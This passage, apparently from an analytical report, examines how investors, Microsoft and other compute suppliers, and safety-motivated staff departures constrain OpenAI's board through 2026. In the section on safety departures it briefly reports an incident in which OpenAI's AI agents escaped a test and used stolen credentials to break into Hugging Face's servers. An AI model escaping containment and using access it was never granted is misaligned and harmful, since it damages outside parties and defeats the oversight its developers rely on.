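Amazon's condition gives the board a financial reason not to postpone a listing, although it does not mention the board. The directors might want to postpone because outside shareholders would press for faster growth, or because they think the moment is dangerous. Each postponement now also delays $35 billion, nearly as much as OpenAI expects to burn in all of 2027.

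OpenAI has already accepted that delay once. Altman cited AI safety, but a New York Times report relayed by Quartz suggests he was waiting for a better price. According to the report, advisers had offered him a choice in June between waiting until 2027 for a $1 trillion valuation and listing sooner for less, and he refused to consider a lower figure. Whichever explanation is right, the condition did not force OpenAI to list.

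### Investors hold back in autumn 2026

OpenAI's latest funding round is an example of investors withholding money. In September, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that some investors then cut their commitments while AI shares were falling, and that OpenAI lowered its target to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. By early December, it had received $11 billion and had given investors more time to join.

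*OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) cites a financial adviser who had not found one wealthy client interested in the round, and who described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. Some of those investors doubted the valuation and the way OpenAI presented its revenue. Their doubts had some basis. In October the company put its annualized revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $50 billion, which was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

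Their complaints were about price and accounts. No investor is reported to have asked for a different director or for more say over safety decisions. Investors who dislike a company's prospects usually offer less for its shares, which is a milder punishment than a walkout. If OpenAI needs $60 billion and is valued at $1.25 trillion before the new money, it must sell 4.6% of the enlarged company. If a dispute with the board halves that valuation, it must sell 8.8%. Existing shareholders, including the Foundation, then give up about another 4% of the company, but OpenAI still gets its $60 billion and can train its next model.

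In terms of the earlier inequality, a low share price does not reduce the company's capability. Only a refusal to invest by nearly all investors would reduce it, and they would have to keep refusing even though each could profit by buying cheaply. That is harder to coordinate than the 2023 threat by OpenAI's employees, who all wanted Sam Altman back.

However, investors now have a better alternative to OpenAI than they had then. Since Anthropic's listing, which raised more than $100 billion, anyone who wants a stake in a leading AI lab can buy its shares on any trading day. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, quotes an investor in both companies who thought their valuations should differ by more than 20%.

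### Cash burn and accounting losses

How long the board could do without new investors depends on how much cash OpenAI has and how fast it spends it. Reported losses are a poor measure of how fast it spends cash. In 2025 OpenAI had a net loss of $38.5 billion, nearly five times the cash it burned. About $17.5 billion of that loss came from items outside its ordinary operations. The other $21 billion or so was the amount by which its costs exceeded its revenue, and some of those costs, such as pay in shares, used no cash either.

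The same problem affects the figures for the third quarter of 2026. Landymore puts the operating loss at $10.9 billion, while Dina cites a Financial Times figure of $13.5 billion. The higher figure includes pay in shares, which probably explains the gap. Neither figure measures how much cash the company spent.

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). In February it had forecast $25 billion for 2026. JRJ reports that OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September.

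### How many months the board could hold out

OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned*). That leaves $41.3 billion of the year's $45 billion for the other three quarters, or an average of $13.8 billion each. If the last quarter matches that average, OpenAI will start 2027 with about $97 billion, which is the $100 billion less $13.8 billion, plus the $11 billion that investors sent in November. Spending in the last quarter may well be above that average, because it sped up during the second half of the year.

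OpenAI told investors in July that it would burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting the $85 billion now forecast for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for 2028 to 2030, or about $64 billion a year. The table shows how long the cash would last from January 2027 if no new investor put in money.

| What happens | Cash burned per month | Months of cash | Months of cash if Amazon pays its $35 billion |
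|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forecasts hold | $3.3 billion in 2027, then $5.4 billion | 23 | 29 |
| Burn exceeds the 2027 forecast by 80%, as it did in 2026 | $6 billion | 16 | 22 |
| Revenue stops growing and costs rise as planned | $7.8 billion | 13 | 17 |

The last row is the most relevant to a serious confrontation, in which customers might hesitate too. OpenAI expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. If revenue instead stayed at the rate expected for the end of 2026, about $13 billion a quarter, OpenAI would take in $52 billion that year and burn $93 billion.

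Directors could not safely wait until the last month of cash to raise more money. American accounting rules require a company to disclose substantial doubt about whether it can pay its bills over the following year. On OpenAI's forecasts, that warning could come after about 11 months without new money, and in the worst case almost at once. Customers and suppliers would probably react to the warning before the cash ran out. A funding round also takes time to arrange, and the present one was still open after three months.

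OpenAI also had an unused credit facility of about $4.7 billion in March 2026, according to Converge Digest, which would pay for about six weeks at the 2027 rate. But banks often keep the right to refuse a loan when a borrower's position worsens, so the directors could not rely on this credit during a crisis.

The board could also cut spending. Revenue of $105 billion and a cash burn of $40 billion imply spending of about $145 billion in 2027, if customers pay promptly. Cutting that by 28% would end the need for new investors, provided revenue held up. Directors content with a smaller and slower OpenAI might accept this.

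Contracts make such a cut difficult. Deutscher reports chip and data centre commitments of more than $665 billion, over six times the company's cash. OpenAI plans to spend even more, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that its projected bill for computing power rose by $256 billion between February and July. The directors can drop plans that OpenAI has not signed, but they can cut a binding contract only if the supplier agrees. Each new commitment to buy computing power means the board will need money from investors again sooner.

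The directors have much more time to respond to a threat from investors than to one from employees. A refusal to invest would become dangerous only after some months, whereas the staff letter of 2023 settled that year's dispute in less than two days. Investors could act faster only by announcing that they would not fund the company under its present board. Employees would then expect their shares to lose value, and the investors' power would again depend on employees' willingness to leave.

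### Can large investors afford to leave?

Some investors have put so much into OpenAI that the board may have power over them. SoftBank has committed about $65 billion, Quartz reports, and took out a $40 billion loan, due in March 2027, to help pay for it. SoftBank's shares fell by more than 12% in a day when the New York Times reported in June that OpenAI might delay its listing, which suggests that OpenAI's directors can hurt SoftBank by changing the listing date.

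Suppose the board dismisses the chief executive and asks SoftBank for another $10 billion. SoftBank disapproves and expects to lose 30% of the new money, or $3 billion. But if it refuses, other investors may lose confidence, and the $65 billion it already has in the company may lose value. A fall of 4.6% would cost it $3 billion. If SoftBank thinks refusing would cause a larger fall, it should invest despite its disapproval, so a threat to withhold the money would not be credible.

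Directors who put the mission above the company's survival gain most from this. An investor can't frighten them with the prospect of collapse, because the investor fears collapse more than they do.

The argument is weaker when there are many investors. Each would like OpenAI to survive on someone else's money, so all of them may hold back even though they would be better off if they all paid. New investors have no stake in the company to protect and can put their money elsewhere. Many of the investors expected to complete the autumn round, including SoftBank and Sequoia, already own part of OpenAI, which suggests that the company is relying on investors with a stake to protect.

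An investor with a large stake can also lack the cash to invest more. SoftBank may be unable to support OpenAI in 2027 even if it wants to, because its loan falls due that March and OpenAI may not have listed by then. The directors would have the same funding gap as if SoftBank had refused. They can be fairly sure that their biggest shareholders won't try to ruin the company, but they can't assume those shareholders will keep funding it.

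### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI plans to go public in 2027 and would sell new shares in the listing. Buyers could not withdraw that money from the company, just as existing investors cannot withdraw theirs. If OpenAI raised $100 billion, about what Anthropic raised, it could fund roughly 19 more months at the spending rate forecast for 2028 to 2030. Amazon's $35 billion would also come due and fund another six or seven months. The board would then not depend on any single investor for years.

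Public shareholders who dislike a decision can sell within seconds, but somebody else buys the shares and the company keeps its cash. These shareholders would also have no say in choosing the directors. Their selling lowers the share price, which makes employees' shares worth less and later fundraising more expensive. The effect on fundraising is mild for a company with several years of cash, but serious for one that has to raise money soon, as OpenAI would again by about 2030 if its forecasts hold.

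A public share price would also let everyone see immediately how OpenAI's value changed after a board decision, whereas in 2023 nobody could say how Altman's dismissal had affected it. The price change might be misleading, since technology shares move a lot for reasons unrelated to the directors. SpaceX's shares fell by 24% within about a week in June 2026, from a peak of $202 to $153. If OpenAI were valued at $1.25 trillion, a similar fall after a dismissal would wipe out $300 billion, and the directors would get the blame whether or not they had caused it.

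Shareholders could sue more easily if OpenAI were listed. To challenge how the directors balance profit against the public benefit, they now need a 2% stake, which is worth $25 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Once a company is listed, Delaware law also lets shareholders sue if their stock is worth at least $2 million. The law defers to directors, so shareholders would rarely win, but the directors could expect a suit after any decision that lowered the share price. Investors could also sue under federal securities law if OpenAI had misled them about its leadership. Directors of a listed company could hardly give a single unexplained phrase as their reason for dismissing a chief executive, as the board did in 2023.

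Borrowing might limit the board more than public shareholders do. OpenAI plans to use debt markets to fund its growth, according to Dina, although it has no credit rating from the major agencies and would have to pay high interest. Lenders can ask for terms that let them demand early repayment if control of the company changes or key executives leave. If OpenAI agreed to such terms, dismissing a key executive could let lenders demand money the company had already spent. Shareholders have not been able to make a similar threat since the 2024 restructuring conditions lapsed.

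The months before the listing are the worst time for the board to fight its investors. A dismissal in early 2027 could cost OpenAI up to $9 billion still missing from the autumn round, Amazon's $35 billion, and a public offering that might raise $100 billion. The total could be as much as $144 billion, about one and a half times the cash OpenAI is likely to have.

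## Microsoft's leverage as OpenAI adds other compute suppliers

OpenAI rents almost all of its computing power. Dina puts its capital spending at $46 million a quarter, which is very little for a company that uses hundreds of thousands of chips. The companies that own those chips could hurt OpenAI faster than its investors could, because ChatGPT would stop immediately if they shut the machines off. In November 2023, Microsoft owned nearly all the chips OpenAI used.

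### What Microsoft held in November 2023

The industry often measures computing power by the electricity the machines draw. OpenAI used about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive provider until January 2025, NBC San Diego reported, so it supplied close to 100% of OpenAI's computing power in 2023. Microsoft could have shut OpenAI down, but apparently never threatened to. Doing so would have alarmed Microsoft's own customers, whom Nadella was trying to reassure that weekend.

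Microsoft had also promised more money than it had paid. Press reports at the time said OpenAI had received only a fraction of the latest $10 billion, and that much of it would come as credits for Microsoft's Azure cloud service. By the end of 2025, Microsoft had still paid only $11.7 billion of its $13 billion commitment, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library. Credits made OpenAI more dependent on Microsoft than cash would have, because OpenAI could not have spent them elsewhere if its board fell out with Microsoft.

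Microsoft's engineers knew OpenAI's systems well. They had built its supercomputers, and Microsoft had won the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, rising later to one for every ten OpenAI staff, according to trial testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra. Microsoft could also take part in "major decisions" that affected how it sold the technology.

But Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology mattered most, because it let Microsoft manage without OpenAI. Microsoft's other advantages only let it damage OpenAI. OpenAI's board controlled the models and the code, but it couldn't stop Microsoft from using them, which is the power Hart and Moore say an owner has.

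Nadella had wanted this protection. In an April 2022 email shown at the trial, he worried that OpenAI would outgrow Microsoft as Microsoft had outgrown IBM, which it once supplied with software. According to GeekWire, he testified that Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, and was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". He therefore insisted on access to whatever OpenAI produced.

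Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models would have lost value quickly without people who could build the next one, and OpenAI's staff would have lost months without the existing models. Microsoft's job offer to the staff would have given it both. The licence did not cover AGI, and the directors decided when OpenAI had reached it, so their one possible defence was to declare that it had. But hardly anyone would have believed them in November 2023, and Microsoft would surely have challenged the declaration in court.

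### Nadella's remark about being "below them, above them"

During the crisis, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was not a hands-off partner to OpenAI: "we are below them, above them and around them". At the trial, Musk's lawyer treated this as an admission that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Nadella answered that he had been talking about technology, and that he had wanted to reassure people who were losing confidence that week that Microsoft would keep its position in AI if OpenAI imploded. Courthouse News quoted him as saying, "It all just doesn't disappear," and "We have agency."

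Nadella's explanation is believable. Microsoft supplied the computers that ran OpenAI's models and sold products built on those models, but it had no vote on the board. Yet the position he described gave him more bargaining power than a vote would have. The directors could threaten Microsoft only with OpenAI's collapse, and Nadella was saying publicly that Microsoft could cope with that.

### How the contract changed

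The two companies have since rewritten their agreement three times. The table gives the main terms Microsoft announced in January 2025 (Microsoft, 2025), in October 2025 with the recapitalization (Microsoft, 2025), and in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

| Term | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's claim on new computing orders | Right of first refusal | None | None, but still "primary" cloud partner |
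| Where OpenAI may sell its products | Developer access to models (the API) only on Azure | API mostly on Azure, other products anywhere | Any cloud, with Azure normally first |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2030 | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Through 2030 | Until experts confirm AGI | Through 2030, whatever happens with AGI, up to a cap |

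Microsoft gave up exclusivity on the day OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, their joint data centre project. It still had a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft each new order before taking it elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right nine months later, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

The October agreement also set different end dates for two parts of Microsoft's licence. Microsoft keeps its rights to the weights and the code for running and adapting models through 2032. Its rights to the confidential methods behind them last only until 2030, or until a panel of experts confirms AGI if that comes sooner. After that, Microsoft could still use OpenAI's finished models but would have less help building successors.

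*Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) notes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud by April 2026. A news report reposted by index.vn links the amended Microsoft agreement to Amazon's $50 billion deal with OpenAI, which had put OpenAI at legal risk under the old terms. Microsoft lost its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in return stopped sharing the revenue it earns from them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

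OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to TagTeam's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Neither company disclosed the cap on these payments, but GeekWire cites a report in The Information that puts it at $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion in revenue. OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, so if the cap counts payments from 2026 on, OpenAI would reach it during 2028. Microsoft's income from OpenAI would then depend on Azure sales and the value of its OpenAI shares.

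### Announced capacity and working capacity

In April 2026 OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had secured (put under contract) more than 10 GW in the United States, over 3 GW of it in the previous 90 days. At the end of 2025 it was using 1.9 GW worldwide. Its most advanced Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, was running at about 0.6 GW in April 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects that the American sites will pass 9 GW only by 2029.

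The next table separates the two for each main supplier. Most of the contract figures come from a list by Converge Digest. The figure for Amazon's extra 2 GW is less certain because it comes from TokenFeed, a news aggregator.

| Supplier | Announced | Known to be running in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $250 billion of Azure services | Unknown, estimated below |
| Oracle | 4.5 GW | About 0.8 GW at Abilene |
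| Amazon | $38 billion over seven years, then another 2 GW | Unknown |
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | Unknown |
| Google | A cloud deal, terms unknown | Unknown |
| TensorWave | 0.46 GW over six years | None until 2027 |

Microsoft probably supplied at least 32% of OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by electricity use, at the end of 2025. OpenAI had used 0.6 GW a year earlier, when Microsoft was still its exclusive provider. OpenAI mostly rents on long contracts, so it probably kept that capacity, and Microsoft must also have added more during the year.

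Payments allow a rougher but more recent estimate. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026. OpenAI's own revenue that quarter was probably $10 billion to $12 billion, and a fifth of that would account for $2 billion to $2.4 billion of the total, leaving about $8 billion for Azure. OpenAI probably also burned about $14 billion in cash, so it spent around $25 billion. If 60% to 75% of this went on computing, Microsoft received between 40% and 55% of the computing budget, so its share has fallen by about half since 2023. But the amount has risen steeply. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the whole year to June.

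Oracle may already matter more than Microsoft for training new models. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at the Stargate site in Abilene, where Oracle owns the newer chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that those chips have the computing power of about a million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. That is nearly 60% of OpenAI's total computing power at the end of 2025.

### What losing a supplier would do

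Economists call it hold-up when one party to a deal demands better terms because the other has come to depend on it. A customer can choose among suppliers before signing, but once it has moved its data and fitted its software to one supplier's machines, leaving is slow and expensive, and the supplier can ask for more. The supplier can usually apply pressure without breaking the contract, by delivering new machines late, giving its own products priority or refusing to renew.

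How much Microsoft can ask for depends on how long OpenAI would need to replace it. TensorWave, a small cloud company, signed its contract with OpenAI in November 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that the company expects to provide the first machines in the first half of 2027 and the last by early 2028. If a data center still has to be built, that takes 18 to 36 months from the start of construction, according to FutureSearch's *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have*.

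Suppose OpenAI uses 1.9 GW of computing capacity, 40% to serve customers and the rest for research, and a supplier suddenly withdraws. The first replacements arrive after four months. After that, OpenAI adds capacity at its 2025 pace, about 0.11 GW a month from all suppliers together.

| Supplier's share | Months until OpenAI has replaced it | Total loss, in months of OpenAI's normal computing | Immediate effect |
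|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22 | 12.8 | ChatGPT and research stop |
| 50% | 13 | 4.2 | ChatGPT runs, research falls by five-sixths |
| 20% | 8 | 1.2 | ChatGPT runs, research falls by a third |

Losing a supplier with five times the capacity does about eleven times the damage, because a larger gap also takes longer to fill. Splitting orders among suppliers therefore reduces the damage from losing any one of them by more than it reduces that supplier's share of orders. The figures are optimistic for larger losses because they assume that other companies have sites ready.

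In the earlier example, the board values the company at 100 and its decision at 40. If losing its only supplier would destroy 90 of the company's value, the board should back down once it thinks the supplier is more than about 44% likely to withdraw. If losing a smaller supplier would destroy only 10, the board can go ahead even when it is sure the supplier will leave.

Small suppliers are unlikely to withdraw together, although doing so could cause as much harm as a large supplier's withdrawal. Employees may resign together, but competing suppliers who agree to boycott a customer risk breaking American competition law, and each would gain by staying and taking the others' business.

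### Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI

OpenAI also has leverage over its suppliers. Microsoft's filings suggest that about 70% of its AI revenue comes from OpenAI (Corden, 2026, *“Around 70%” of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*). OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion in unpaid bills in June 2026. In the quarter when OpenAI signed the $250 billion contract, Microsoft's backlog of commercial orders rose from $392 billion to $625 billion (Microsoft, *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*). Most of that rise must have come from OpenAI. Microsoft has signed $329.1 billion of leases that have not started yet, mainly for data centres (Microsoft, *Form 10-K*, 2026). It would have to pay for those buildings even if OpenAI stopped using Azure.

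These figures make a sudden break much less attractive to Microsoft than it was in 2023. But while chips are scarce, Microsoft depends on OpenAI less than the figures suggest, because it could rent the machines OpenAI uses to someone else. Among OpenAI's newer suppliers, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave already rent computing power to Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, and could move capacity there.

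Microsoft has also reduced its need for OpenAI's models. Its AI chief told staff in October 2026 that the company had trained a better model than OpenAI's flagship with a quarter of the computing power (Ehsan, 2026, *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*). If Microsoft has good models of its own, it has less reason to intervene in a dispute at OpenAI. It would also be a better place for OpenAI's researchers to go than it was in 2023.

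### Do more suppliers make the board freer?

There is a strong case that OpenAI's other suppliers weaken Microsoft's leverage, at least over computing. In 2023, a board at odds with Microsoft had nowhere else to run ChatGPT. Now it could keep ChatGPT running on machines from Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave while it looked for more capacity.

However, the new suppliers are less independent of one another than their number suggests. OpenAI's computing fleet runs mostly on Nvidia chips, whichever cloud company owns them, and Nvidia is also one of OpenAI's largest investors. The TensorWave contract slightly reduces this dependence because it uses chips from AMD, Nvidia's competitor. Replacing a large cloud company would also mean turning to other large ones, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates.

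Microsoft also keeps its licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, however little computing OpenAI buys from Azure. That licence was its most useful asset in 2023. It is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI could grant similar licences to other companies, which would give departing staff more places to continue working from OpenAI's models.

The bigger objection is that OpenAI must pay for much of the capacity whether or not it has the revenue. If the board delayed a model and revenue in 2027 came in 10% below forecast, the year's cash burn would grow from $40 billion to $50.5 billion. If OpenAI could rent $10.5 billion less computing, the burn would stay at $40 billion and the delay would be much easier to afford. Contracts of six or seven years also bind future directors.

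OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, disputes that the commitments are so rigid. She wrote in January 2026 that the company commits capital "in tranches" as demand appears, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026). This may well be true of later stages, which OpenAI can decline, but it helps less with machines already running. Friar herself has treated the obligations as a constraint. According to Mawson's *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (2026), she thought OpenAI should put its finances on a firmer footing before going public, partly because of these obligations.

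More suppliers also means more companies with a stake in who runs OpenAI. In 2023, Nadella opposed adding Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, to the board, and nobody from Amazon was there to object. Next time, Amazon, Oracle, Nvidia and SoftBank would all have billions at stake and be able to call the chair directly. They might unite behind a chief executive who had promised all of them growth, but they would probably disagree about a new director. That disagreement would give the board more room than it had when Microsoft was the only company it needed to satisfy.

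### Who gains the freedom, the board or management?

Management gets most of the everyday benefit of having more suppliers. Executives negotiate the contracts, know the people on the other side, and can now play suppliers off against each other, while directors mainly approve the result. Rajan and Zingales would expect this to strengthen the executives, since suppliers used to dealing with them may trust nobody else. Each large contract also gives management a new argument against slowing down, because OpenAI would still have to pay for the compute.

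The board meanwhile lost its power to end Microsoft's rights to new technology by declaring AGI, since neither the licence to OpenAI's models nor the revenue share would now stop at that point. The power was perhaps too drastic to use, but it was one of the few ways the directors could threaten Microsoft, and they could use it without management's help.

In an open fight with management, though, the contracts could help the board, because they belong to OpenAI, not to its chief executive. TensorWave, for example, will reserve its machines for OpenAI alone. A dismissed chief executive who wanted to start a rival would need a supplier with a lot of uncommitted capacity, and OpenAI has already reserved much of what several suppliers plan to build. A supplier could give him OpenAI's share only by breaking its contract or persuading the board to release the capacity.

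## Departures over safety compared with a walkout in support of management

In November 2023, employees threatened to leave OpenAI unless their chief executive returned. Since then, a much smaller number have left because they thought the company was careless about the risks of AI. Their departures have not changed who runs OpenAI or, as far as outsiders know, stopped a product, but a few led to lasting reforms.

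### The record since 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Sutskever did not publicly cite safety concerns as a reason, but Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

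Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI governance, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement, although he expected this to cost him vested equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. In August he estimated that only about 16 of the about 30 people who had been working on AGI risks at OpenAI were left. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on whether it and the world were ready for AGI, resigned in October, and OpenAI disbanded his AGI Readiness team.

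David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 product launches, resigned two years later (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he said that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). One of his examples was a break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its AI agents escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

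| Date | Who left | What OpenAI did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Kokotajlo | Dropped its threat to vested equity in May, after press reports |
| May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike | Dissolved their team and created a Safety and Security Committee |
| By August 2024 | About 14 of 30 AGI safety staff, by Kokotajlo's estimate | No known change |
| October 2024 | Brundage | Disbanded the AGI Readiness team |
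| October 2026 | Robinson | Said it keeps strengthening its safety practices |

The committee is the most important item in the table. OpenAI announced it two weeks after Sutskever and Leike left, and VentureBeat described it as an attempt to address the safety concerns. The attorneys general later made the committee's power to halt releases a condition of the recapitalization. The departures may therefore have helped create the power the board can now use most easily. But OpenAI announced the committee when it said it was training its next major model, and it might have wanted one anyway.

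### Why safety departures had less effect

About 14 people, roughly 1% of OpenAI's staff, left AGI safety work over several months, while 97% of the staff had signed the 2023 letter by the end of one day.

Leaving one at a time also does less damage than leaving all at once. If 14 people leave at an even pace over seven months and the company takes three months to replace each of them, about six jobs are empty at any moment, compared with 14 if they all leave on the same day.

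Most of those who left did not set conditions for staying. The 2023 letter, by contrast, contained three demands that the board could meet overnight. Leike and Robinson gave their reasons publicly only after they had decided to leave, so OpenAI could not have kept them by making concessions. Robinson's complaint was also about the company's culture, which directors cannot change with a vote.

The people who left went to different places. Leike joined Anthropic, Sutskever founded his own company, Kokotajlo started a nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI, and Brundage went into independent policy research. No company offered to hire them as a group, as Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023, so colleagues who were unsure about leaving had no group to follow.

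The employees who left over safety also had no powerful business allies. Thrive Capital and Microsoft wanted Altman back partly because they expected him to keep OpenAI growing. A more cautious company would probably release its products later and earn less in the meantime, so investors and suppliers have little reason to support people who ask for caution. No large shareholder is known to have threatened to withhold money when a safety team closed.

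OpenAI could also keep selling its products without these employees. A lab can release a model without the people who would have looked for its dangers, and may even release it sooner. But products sometimes depend on safety research. While working on safety at OpenAI, Paul Christiano helped develop a way to train models on people's judgments of their answers, which the company later used to make ChatGPT.

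Hirschman gave another reason in his 1970 book. The customers who care most about quality would complain loudest when it declines, but they are often the first to leave. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes how companies can make this worse by eliminating critics' teams in reorganizations, as happened to idealistic staff who spoke out about safeguards at Meta, Google and Twitter. OpenAI closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams after their leaders left, so the remaining critics lost their place in the organization as well as their colleagues.

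However, protest at OpenAI continued after 2024. In July 2026, 394 employees signed an open letter about slowing down AI development, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. That is about 9% of the workforce and many times the number who had left over safety. Some signatories must have been new recruits or become critical because of recent events, although the letter might have drawn even more support if the earlier critics had stayed.

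### If 300 researchers left together

If 300 researchers resigned on the same day because they thought OpenAI was about to release a dangerous model, some of the explanations for the weak effect of earlier departures would no longer apply.

| Explanation | Would it still apply to the 300? |
|---|---|
| Too few people leave | No, if they include the people who train the largest models |
| They leave one at a time | No |
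| They make no demand | Only if they resign before stating their terms |
| They have no shared destination | Partly |
| Investors and suppliers do not support them | Probably |
| Products continue without them | Yes for existing products, but perhaps not for the next model |
| Fewer critics remain inside | Yes, and the loss would be much greater |

Anthropic could afford to hire all 300, and moving there would appeal to people who think it is more careful than OpenAI. It would appeal less to those who think every lab is moving too fast, since they would be helping OpenAI's closest competitor go faster. A threat to leave over safety may therefore be harder to coordinate than one in support of a chief executive whom everyone can follow.

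Investors would probably still side with management, unless they thought the model could cause an accident that would ruin their investment, in which case they would want caution for commercial reasons. Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would have less to fear from staff moving between them than SoftBank, which has staked so much on OpenAI.

Hirschman's problem would get worse. If all 300 departing employees had signed the July letter, only 94 signers would remain among 4,200 employees, and their share of the staff would fall from about 9% to about 2%. A threat to leave avoids this loss as long as nobody has to carry it out.

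### Cases in which a few people had influence

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign his exit agreement is one reason to think that departures over safety can have a significant effect. It helped bring the agreement's terms to public attention, and OpenAI soon dropped its threat to vested equity. But this concession was unusually easy to win, because the terms threatened the wealth of everyone who worked there, including people with no interest in AI safety, and dropping them did not delay a product.

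The change mattered later because OpenAI also released most former employees from their promise not to criticize it. Center for AI Safety's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* describes an April 2025 letter in which former staff and outside experts urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the restructuring. The same month, twelve former employees asked the court hearing Musk's lawsuit to consider a brief supporting nonprofit control. In May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

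Former employees could tell the attorneys general from experience what OpenAI had promised its staff, which outside critics could not. But officials were already examining the plan, and it is impossible to separate the letter's effect from that of their own review. The former employees' influence on the courts is even harder to trace. Their brief and Rosie Campbell's later testimony gave Musk's side evidence from people who had worked at OpenAI, but neither gave former employees any power over the board.

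Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was appointed to the Foundation's board in September 2026. He led work on aligning language models at OpenAI until 2021, then founded a research nonprofit whose evaluation team became METR. OpenAI needed a new director because the attorneys general had set a deadline for a second Foundation director outside the company's board. That requirement doesn't explain why it chose someone with Christiano's background, and pressure over safety may have influenced the choice. He has only one of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board and no vote on the company's board.

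Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI researching pre-training, the first stage of building a model, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction. His post drew more than 100 million views within days and led three senators with very different views on AI to support the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). His exit also prompted key staff who stayed at Anthropic to endorse his view publicly, a response that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, contrasts with earlier resignations.

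Three days after Coxon's post, Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access to OpenAI. Coxon alone should not get the credit, because the Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed many people in the industry. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the break-in also contributed to Coxon's decision to resign. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) partly attributes the surge in public concern to calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies. Anthropic could presumably replace one researcher, so Coxon's influence came through publicity.

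### Pressure from employees who stay

Employees have also tried to influence OpenAI without threatening to leave. In June 2024, thirteen people, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees, published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to allow open criticism by staff and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

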